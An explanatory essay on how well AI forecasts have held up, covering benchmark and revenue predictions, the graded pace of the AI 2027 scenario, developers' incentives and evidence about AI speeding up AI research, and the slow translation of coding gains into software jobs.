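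| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark medians are good for year-ahead forecasts in a fast-moving field. The respondents expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, while most LEAP panellists, asked months later, expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. But the near-perfect FrontierMath figure is partly luck, because two opposite errors nearly cancelled out. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which it said scored about 24%. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median from after it was about 10% above.

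Respondents also estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. On weapons, many forecasters had reasoned that a model would struggle to invent a new threat. But a model could also meet OpenAI's criteria by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training, and Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 did so.

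Respondents made their largest error on revenue. Annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, grew almost fivefold in 2025, a surprise that respondents had not allowed for. Some gave ranges that they thought were 80% likely to contain the answer. Only 58% of the revenue ranges did, compared with 87% for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified.

The AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey and made the same mistake. She reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She also wrote that she had "completely bombed" the revenue question, where her forecast was about $17 billion. She predicted revenue of $110 billion for December 2026, with a range from $60 billion to $300 billion.

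Revenue continued to beat most forecasts in 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading developers may prove too high. These figures are evidence that customers find AI useful, but they provide little evidence about jobs. Forecasters who expected little change in 2025 were right about jobs.

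Cotra follows AI for a living, yet progress in 2026 was uneven compared with her forecasts. In January she named ten tasks in five areas and predicted that AI would probably manage half of the tasks by the end of the year and probably not the other half. By mid-August, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026), AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. In mathematics it was far ahead of her forecasts, with perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad and proofs of more than a dozen open questions. But no AI had organised a wedding for 100 guests, and it was unclear whether one had organised a child's birthday party. Cotra acknowledges that her tasks had to be easy to specify, and that such tasks also tend to be easier for AI.

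### The pace of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) presents a scenario for the next few years with numerical forecasts. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely year, though their median dates were later. The most likely year and the median can differ widely. For example, a forecaster might give an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, more than in any other single year, and still think it 70% likely to happen after 2027.

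The forecasters graded their scenario by measuring the pace of events as a fraction of the pace they had predicted. If events that the scenario fits into six and a half months take ten, the pace is 65%. The scenario predicted that a leading AI company would be valued at $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, so on this measure events moved at about a third of the predicted speed. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

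Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February 2026 that progress was at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. By July, a preliminary estimate using newer data was about 75%. Dividing a forecast period by the pace gives the adjusted period, so 24 months becomes about 37 months at 65% or 32 months at 75%, delay factors of roughly 1.5 and 1.3. An event the scenario placed in April 2027 would then arrive in May 2028 at 65% or December 2027 at 75%.

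The method of averaging affects the result at least as much as the extra five months of data. The 65% figure is an average across categories of predictions, which keeps a category with many predictions from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84% in the same month, and at 84% the 24 months become only 29. One of the measures, the time horizon for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, was also in dispute. It was growing at 104% of the pace in the authors' 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error.

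A single figure for the pace is also a poor guide if the pace changes. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated the pace at 70% to 90% in August. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level reached five months later in the scenario. Three months earlier, the most aggressive of their own forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large. They now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027.

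The November estimate is much less certain than a benchmark score. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate, and the authors published quickly and warned of possible errors. They are independent of the developers but not neutral, because they argue that the forecast makes it urgent to pause or slow the development of the most capable AI.

### Why most forecasts were too slow

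In early 2025, forecasters didn't know whether AI would keep improving at the faster rate seen since 2024 or return to the older, slower one. The difference was large for forecasts of METR's time horizon. A horizon of one hour grows to about six hours in 18 months if it doubles every seven months, and to about 23 hours if it doubles every four. A compromise forecast of 12 hours would have been wrong by about a factor of two either way. Todd says his early forecasts often fell about halfway between the two trends, and the faster one continued. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports similar corrections toward faster progress. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland cut his to four and a half.

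Hedging was reasonable, given what people knew. Another error Todd describes was misreading the data. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who expects it to keep gaining two percentage points every six months will predict 12% after two more years, but if the score keeps doubling, it will reach 64%. Low scores on a difficult test look like slow progress, but they may be the early part of a steep curve. The doubling has to stop as the score nears 100%, and it can stop sooner. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to keep climbing until the benchmark was nearly saturated, which helps explain why the median forecast was seven points too high.

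Forecasters can also project a trend correctly but start from the wrong figure. The AI Digest survey gave the companies' combined revenue at the end of 2024 as $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that figure dated from August. The true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the survey's figure, and the same growth from the correct base would have given about $22 billion. The outdated figure therefore accounts for roughly two-fifths of the shortfall, and faster growth than forecasters expected accounts for the rest.

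Some errors came from wrong beliefs about AI or the companies that make it. Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 because he had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new insights. On Cybench, some forecasters wrongly expected developers to avoid publishing high scores for fear of scrutiny, though their prediction about AI itself might have been sound.

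Of these errors, the stale figure is the easiest to fix and the choice of trend is the hardest. The tournament found that trend lines beat individual forecasters, but this helps little when a field has two trend lines to choose from.

### Does short-run accuracy carry over to long-run dates?

The misses by forecasters who expected slower progress are weaker evidence against them than their number suggests, because AI outcomes tend to move together. A better training method can raise scores in mathematics, general knowledge and reading at the same time. If the tournament's four AI outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. The evidence would then favour the experts by about 65 to 1. At the other extreme, a single cause might have decided all four. The chance of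 all four happening could then be as high as the chance of the least likely one, the Olympiad gold, which superforecasters put at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%. That would reduce the experts' advantage to less than 4 to 1. The actual advantage lies somewhere between these two ratios.

Like Todd's sample, these forecasts come from an unusually fast period, which favours people who expect rapid change. The hydrogen and carbon-capture results show how such people fare when a technology disappoints. Few forecasts of any kind have been settled, and Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field has too few to test whether forecasters' probabilities are reliable.

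Even a well-tested record over one or two years might reveal little about who is right on AGI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 forecast the five benchmarks slightly less accurately than people who expected it later, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.39). Two forecasters can agree that benchmark scores will rise sharply and still disagree by decades about AGI, because only one of them thinks that high scores lead quickly to useful work. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions also had almost no correlation with their views on the long-term risks to humanity. This is only indirect evidence about timelines, since those views concerned risks rather than dates.

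Forecasters who share a model can disagree nearly as much. In August 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland each forecast when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo was 90% confident it would happen by April 2030, and Lifland was 90% confident it would happen by October 2070.

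LEAP's experts and superforecasters now expect AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they did in 2025, but their dates for AGI are still far later than the developers'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11. The median expert predicted that the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate would be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Yet the experts' median date for AGI was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

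For this panel, AGI meant a system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median date of 2050 assumes that this happens. Combining the two answers gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039.

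Forecasts of how a panel will vote are easy to misreport. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects that the institute presented another LEAP result as the probability of rapid AI progress. Respondents had estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Someone certain that a quarter would choose it would answer 25%, even if they saw no chance of "rapid" winning the vote.

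Superforecasters may no longer be the group that expects the slowest progress. They now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than experts and nine years earlier than the public. They also expect AI to beat a superforecaster benchmark in forecasting by 2028, again earlier than the other groups. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to calling this group "bullish". Many of the superforecasters thought that beating the test would mean little and that it favoured AI, because it includes many questions about weather, sports and finance, where data is plentiful.

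The next large set of questions from the 2022 tournament will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%, while the heads of the leading developers expect AGI by about that year.

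## What do developers know that outsiders do not, and what do they gain from an early date?

Outside forecasters work mainly from released models and published scores. Developers also see their unreleased models, training runs in progress, plans for computing power, and how much their own staff rely on AI. This makes their statements about timelines better informed than most, but also less impartial, because predicting an early date can bring them money, recruits and political attention.

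### What developers can see

The fullest outside view of this private information comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave METR figures on each stage of training and the computing power it used, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts of a future model's performance, and interviews with staff, according to METR's list as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better AI systems.

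The unreleased models showed that progress had not simply jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that it had. METR's central estimate, that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, surprised METR's own staff. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while Anthropic had estimated its own speed-up at 1.5 times or more six weeks before the report. METR's range starts at 1.3, so Greenblatt may not be far wrong, but Anthropic was closer to the central estimate.

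Sarma and colleagues consider AI's contribution to AI research the most relevant early sign of a rapid rise in capabilities. They think the labs are best placed to track it, and that outsiders working from indirect signals would do far worse. But inside information is better evidence about what models can do now than about when AGI will arrive. Much of the unpublished evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret it.

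### What an early date is worth

Investors are the most obvious audience for an early date. 鲍 reported in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注* that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, told a Berkeley conference in August 2026 that recursive self-improvement was the core investment thesis behind the industry's capital spending. Google was spending about $200 billion on AI data centres and equipment in 2026, and Sekhon admitted that AI revenue could not yet support the industry's spending. At the same event, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027 or 2028. While revenue falls short, investors have to judge the spending by what AI might become, and they will be more willing to wait if they expect that in two years rather than twenty.

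The spending also suggests that the companies mean what they say. Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment as a real signal because investors lose money if they are wrong. But a large bet can be worth making without a high probability of success. If success were worth $1 trillion to Google, a 20% chance of it would justify spending $200 billion. Sekhon thought recursive self-improvement would probably come within a few years, but he also argued that it would be unwise to bet against it, and even someone who thought it fairly unlikely could agree with that second claim.

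Some academics suspect that companies' warnings about AI serve the same commercial purpose as their promises. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quotes Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, as saying that companies had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". He thinks a company makes the public dependent on it by calling its technology too dangerous for anyone else to operate.

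OpenAI's conduct in September 2026 fits both the suspicious reading and the generous one. Three days after launching GPT-6 Astra, the company published figures on how much work agents were doing for its researchers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The figures were good publicity for a company selling agents. But on the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). Sales campaigns rarely include a request for regulation, though Kersting might reply that this request was part of the marketing.

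Early dates could also be common inside the companies without anyone exaggerating or changing their mind. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI's future at Cambridge, told Barfield that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for the companies developing them. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 AI researchers expect AGI within five years. If half of those 200 join a developer, but only a tenth of the other 800 do, then 100 of the developers' 180 researchers will expect AGI that soon. That is 56% of the staff, compared with 20% of the field.

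Because optimists are more likely to join developers, agreement among insiders is weaker evidence that they are right, but it doesn't follow that the academics are right. In a survey from early 2025 that Barfield cites, more than three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Researchers also badly underestimated what AI would do in mathematics over the next two years. The people who joined developers may have been optimistic because they understood the technology better.

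### Reasons to say less

Developers also have reasons to play down what their models can do, especially when an ability is dangerous. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI reported that in the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work it analysed. Researchers used most of the freed chips for other models, so the total barely changed. But the finding still slowed work on the company's newest model, and the prospect of such a delay gives a less scrupulous developer a reason not to look very hard for dangerous abilities.

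Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company reaches it when progress runs at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In the filing for its share offering, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in its study, concluded from METR's report in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic's claim was more cautious, and it appeared in a document that can expose a company to lawsuits if it misleads investors.

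An earlier dispute also concerned whether Anthropic was saying too little. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. METR thought a staff survey cited in the report showed little about the overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also objected that Anthropic had missed the possibility of a substantial speed-up before AI fully automated research. Six months later, Anthropic told investors that it might be about to cross a threshold for such a speed-up.

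A developer might also prefer to say less about job losses, since a company that sells AI to employers gains little from a reputation for causing unemployment. Altman and Amodei both softened their warnings in May 2026, a month before OpenAI filed for its stock market listing. But the job losses they had warned of had not appeared, which was reason enough to soften the warnings.

### Has any motive moved a forecast?

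It is still only a suspicion that any of these motives has changed a published date. Good evidence would be an internal plan with a later date than the one the company gave investors, or a date that moved closer before each round of fundraising and further away after it. The existing evidence consists of coincidences in timing and differences in what companies told different audiences. OpenAI published a plan with a 2028 milestone on the day it filed for its listing. In March 2025, Anthropic gave the White House a narrower and earlier range than Amodei gave the Council on Foreign Relations that same month. Anthropic might have wanted to hurry the government, or Amodei might speak more loosely on stage than his staff write.

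Some evidence suggests that the leaders were responding to research. Between late 2024 and January 2025, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all became more confident that powerful AI was near. Their companies had different owners and financial needs, but new training methods had just begun to produce rapid gains in reasoning, which became public with OpenAI's o3 in December 2024. AI 2027, whose forecasters work for no developer, also predicts that AI will surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. Early dates in general can therefore be explained without commercial motives, though such motives could still have shifted a particular date by a year or two without being detected.

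### How far a claim should move a listener

A listener does not have to settle whether a developer is sincere. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, requires only an estimate of how likely the developer would be to make the claim if it were true and how likely if it were false. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near. A chief executive would announce that it was near with probability 0.9 if that were so, and with probability 0.6 if it were not, because an early date is useful either way. After the announcement, the listener's probability should be:

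(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 27%

In 100 such situations, the executive would make the announcement 66 times, and AGI would be near in only 18 of them. Now suppose that the listener instead learns that an outside evaluator has watched a company's models complete several weeks of research unaided. If such a result has a probability of 0.6 when AGI is near and 0.1 when it is not, the calculation becomes:

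(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 ÷ 0.20 = 60%

The evaluator's result moves the listener much further because it would rarely occur if AGI were far away.

Under the same assumptions, silence is more informative than the announcement. An executive would stay silent with probability 0.1 if AGI were near and 0.4 if it were not, so silence should lower the listener's estimate from 20% to about 6%. Further announcements add evidence only if the executives reach their conclusions independently. Five independent announcements would raise the estimate to about 65%, but five from executives who always said the same thing would leave it at 27%.

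Much of the disagreement over whether to believe developers is about the 0.6. Someone who thinks executives are more scrupulous might use 0.3, and the same announcement would then raise the probability to 43%.

### METR's measurements

METR's latest results come closest to the evaluator's evidence in the example. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models and found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the horizons reached 27 hours.

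The results were much weaker on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The gap between the two kinds of task fits Epoch AI's finding that the three measures on which AI progress had accelerated were mostly about programming and mathematics. Epoch AI cautioned that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

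Outsiders have tested METR's method. Before METR published its November results, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks taking people two to thirty minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while longer tasks became steadily harder. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases, and a straight line on METR's chart can hide that difference.

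Another reanalysis found the trend more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case. But if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical skilled workers, by about as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. A 27-hour horizon could then be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used stronger testers on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

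METR's study of Anthropic is harder for others to verify. Its main published measure is an internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, and its reasons for attributing most of the continuing speed-up to AI are redacted. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

Cotra checked whether a doubling was plausible by estimating how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work. Models improve through better methods and more computing power. If only the methods improve faster, they have to do so at two to three times the previous rate to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, or four to nine times. Later discoveries are also harder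 to make, so she put the present figure at about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cotra's estimate is very rough and METR's own research has found that people struggle to judge such effects accurately.

### OpenAI's agents at work

OpenAI's November 2026 report measures how often agents finish the tasks that its researchers actually give them. Besides the 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models), according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). OpenAI was measuring its own staff and products, and in its September analysis it left out cases whose outcome was uncertain. If many of those were failures, the published success rates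 were too high. But a company interested only in advertising probably wouldn't have published a 75% failure rate.

The report also covers code, experiments and spending on agents, which are easier to count than progress. OpenAI says its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October, nearly four times as much as in mid-August. This shows how much researchers use agents, but not how much faster they make discoveries. If coding takes up half of a ten-day project and AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project still takes five and a half days, because the other half takes as long as before. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these counts. It also notes that its researchers are running more experiments partly because they have more computing power.

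Agents' results on real work can fall far short of their results on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. His estimates for September 2026 were 26.7 hours for the best models on METR's scale, about twelve minutes for tasks inside OpenAI, and about nine minutes for tasks inside Google. The METR figure was 133 times the OpenAI figure and 177 times the Google figure. Comparing the same models on both scales is fairer, and it reduced the ratios to 33 and 41, which are still very large.

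Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a general index of AI capabilities, which he acknowledges may not be the best guide. Another objection is that some tasks were impossible. If 15% of the researchers' requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Anthropic's models may also be far ahead of the others, but it has not published comparable data.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

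Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reached a more modest conclusion about the company's own research. It found that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved, but that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) gives some of the evidence. Google's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Argon had scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment.

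In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes this as AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. Sekhon had used a much stricter standard in August, when he said that models were still far from being able to redesign themselves independently. In Kavukcuoglu's looser sense, AI could be a major help without having changed the overall pace by October. The pace may also have picked up after that, as Google released new models.

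The two audiences may also matter, since a company has reason to describe risks as manageable in a safety report and to sound impressive in an interview about a run of successful releases. Nothing published shows which of these explanations is right. Google's report has separate sections on outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, but no such section for its findings on the pace of research.

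### Disclosure that would make forecasts easier to trust

The most useful disclosures are those a developer would struggle to make if its forecast were wrong. At a minimum, a developer should define what it is forecasting, because without a definition no later event can count against the forecast. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress is better than most definitions of AGI because it specifies a pace, a baseline and a cause. Developers could also attach probabilities to their dates. "AGI by 2028" might mean a 30% or a 90% chance, and a government should respond differently to each.

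Archived predictions would give outsiders a record to check. Anthropic has already given METR forecasts of a future model's performance. If METR kept such forecasts sealed until the model came out and then published them, Anthropic could protect its plans and still show how accurate its predictions were.

Internal measurements would be more useful if companies reported them in the same way. Google found no significant acceleration, while METR estimated a doubling at Anthropic. The companies may really differ, or Google and METR may have counted different things. A common format could include success rates by length of task, the share of cases left out, the amount of human help, and the growth in computing power. OpenAI supports mandatory public tracking of progress towards recursive self-improvement. Sarma and colleagues warn that a company acting alone may hesitate to publish such figures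 for fear of helping competitors or attracting regulators.

Giving outside evaluators access to the redacted evidence would at least partly address the problem. In its agreement with Anthropic, METR kept the right to disclose that the company had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on that information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know that METR had a stronger case than it could print, but they can't judge that case. They also have to trust METR, which receives access and free use of models from the companies it studies, although its criticism of Anthropic in May suggests that these benefits have not secured its approval. A second evaluator with the same access could say whether the redacted evidence establishes METR's conclusion or is only consistent with it.

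## When do new AI capabilities change jobs and institutions?

Professional software engineers could keep their jobs for years after AI can write software as well as they do, so a government could misjudge when job losses will come even if a developer correctly predicts the month AI gains that ability. Employers first have to find the AI reliable and affordable, fit it into their systems and reorganise work around it, and even then they may want more engineers rather than fewer. Job losses can also come early, because some employers cut jobs in expectation of abilities that AI doesn't yet have.

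### One occupation, step by step

Software engineering is a good occupation to follow through these steps because AI is especially capable there, adoption has been fast and few regulations limit it. Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) chose it for the same reasons in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. They regard AI as a "normal technology" that will take decades to spread through the economy.

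Poor reliability is the first obstacle. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will complete a 50-step job without error only about 8% of the time. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan helped write a paper proposing that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. They also cite a study of programmers who shared logs of their sessions with coding agents. Only 44% of the agents' code remained in the versions the programmers saved, and code that agents wrote with little supervision introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code that people wrote without agents. The programmers were volunteers, so these figures may not be typical.

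The agent also has to be worth its cost, including the time of whoever checks its work. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, which comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. Few employers would pay that to help one programmer, though lighter use may already be worthwhile. If the price of the same work halved every year, it would still be $75,000 after three years. A capability can therefore exist for years before most companies can afford to use it heavily.

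Integration means giving the agent access to the company's code, test systems and records, and deciding what it may change. Many companies have barely begun this work. J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, asks companies preparing AI-related layoffs whether they have a tested AI application ready to take over the jobs. Nine times out of ten, he says, they don't and haven't started on one.

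Companies then have to reorganise. Electric motors went on sale in the 1880s but did not become common in factories until the 1920s, because owners had to redesign buildings laid out around a single steam-driven shaft. In software, the equivalent problem is that agents write code faster than people can review it. Narayanan and Kapoor divide an engineer's work into deciding what to build, building it, and checking and delivering the result. AI has greatly reduced the work of building, but engineers still have to understand the system well enough to do the other two parts. Simon Willison, a prominent programmer, says supervising agents leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 a.m.

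Regulation and liability also slow adoption, more in some fields than in others. A company can release a game without anyone's permission, but medical software may need a regulator's approval. In either case, the company is accountable to its customers if the software fails, so it has a reason to keep people checking the code.

The number of jobs also depends on demand. Suppose AI halves the labour needed for each piece of software, and the price falls as a result. Employers will need the same number of engineers if customers buy twice as much software, 50% more if they buy three times as much, and 25% fewer if they buy only one and a half times as much. Narayanan and Kapoor expect strong demand because the amount of software produced has already grown a millionfold. They contrast this with farming, where machines reduced employment because people can eat only so much.

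AI's effects can differ even between closely related jobs. US statistics separate programmers, who mainly write code, from software engineers, who also decide what to build and check the result. The number of programmers has been shrinking, and Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is speeding up a decline that began long before it.

### More code than software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) provide the clearest measurement of these bottlenecks in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives their estimates of the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

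| Stage of production | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared in most of them, but total use of new apps in the three months after release did not rise in any of them. Either the extra apps were poor or people had not yet found them.

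To explain the pattern, the study uses a formula in which the output of AI and the effort of people are poor substitutes for each other. A simplified version, with the illustrative assumption that both matter equally, is:

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the work that AI supplies and H is human effort, and both start at 1. The exponent of −3 follows from the study's estimated elasticity of substitution, 0.25, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, neither can replace the other. Doubling A raises output by 21%, but making A infinite raises it by only 26%, because human effort then limits output.

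These estimates may not apply to software in general. The study leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use, and most software engineers work for companies outside the software industry. It measured quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. Programmers may also adopt AI tools just as they start a busy project, which would exaggerate the effect. To reduce this problem, Demirer and colleagues matched people on their earlier activity. As a check, they ran the same comparison on coding tools that don't use AI.

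### Layoffs and payrolls

US employment figures show no wave of job losses. Unemployment fell to 4% in November 2026, far below the 10% to 20% that Amodei had said AI could cause by 2030. Employers did cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000 (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026), but high interest rates and inflation may explain the weak hiring (CBS News, *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026).

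Total employment figures are too crude to reveal an effect as small as the one economists at the bank Goldman Sachs estimate. Using a model, they estimated that as of June, AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month, reports Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. An ordinary government revision to the September and October figures was much larger, removing 78,000 jobs, or 39,000 a month.

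Goldman also counted 208,000 announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, about 5,000 a month. The count excludes vacancies that employers never fill and teams that shrink as people leave.

The count may also include layoffs that AI did not cause. In a survey cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, 59% of US hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounded better than financial trouble. The payments company Block cited AI as the reason when it cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. New York State asks employers to tick a box on mass-layoff notices if AI played a part. By late May, only one company had done so, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers laid off. Companies may have reasons to leave the box empty, but executives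 blame AI more readily in public than on an official form.

Monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI also vary too much to reflect changes in what AI can do. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counted a record 38,579 such cuts in May and only 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable between those months, so the drop probably reflects a few large announcements in May or a change in the reasons companies gave for cuts.

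AI can also lead companies to cut jobs it hasn't taken over. Lichtenberg cites Andy Challenger of the same firm, who said in April that money that used to pay for some jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI had taken over the work. Companies worldwide will have invested more than $1 trillion in AI in 2026. Some of that money creates jobs, at least temporarily. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, a larger measured effect on hiring than that of AI doing people's work.

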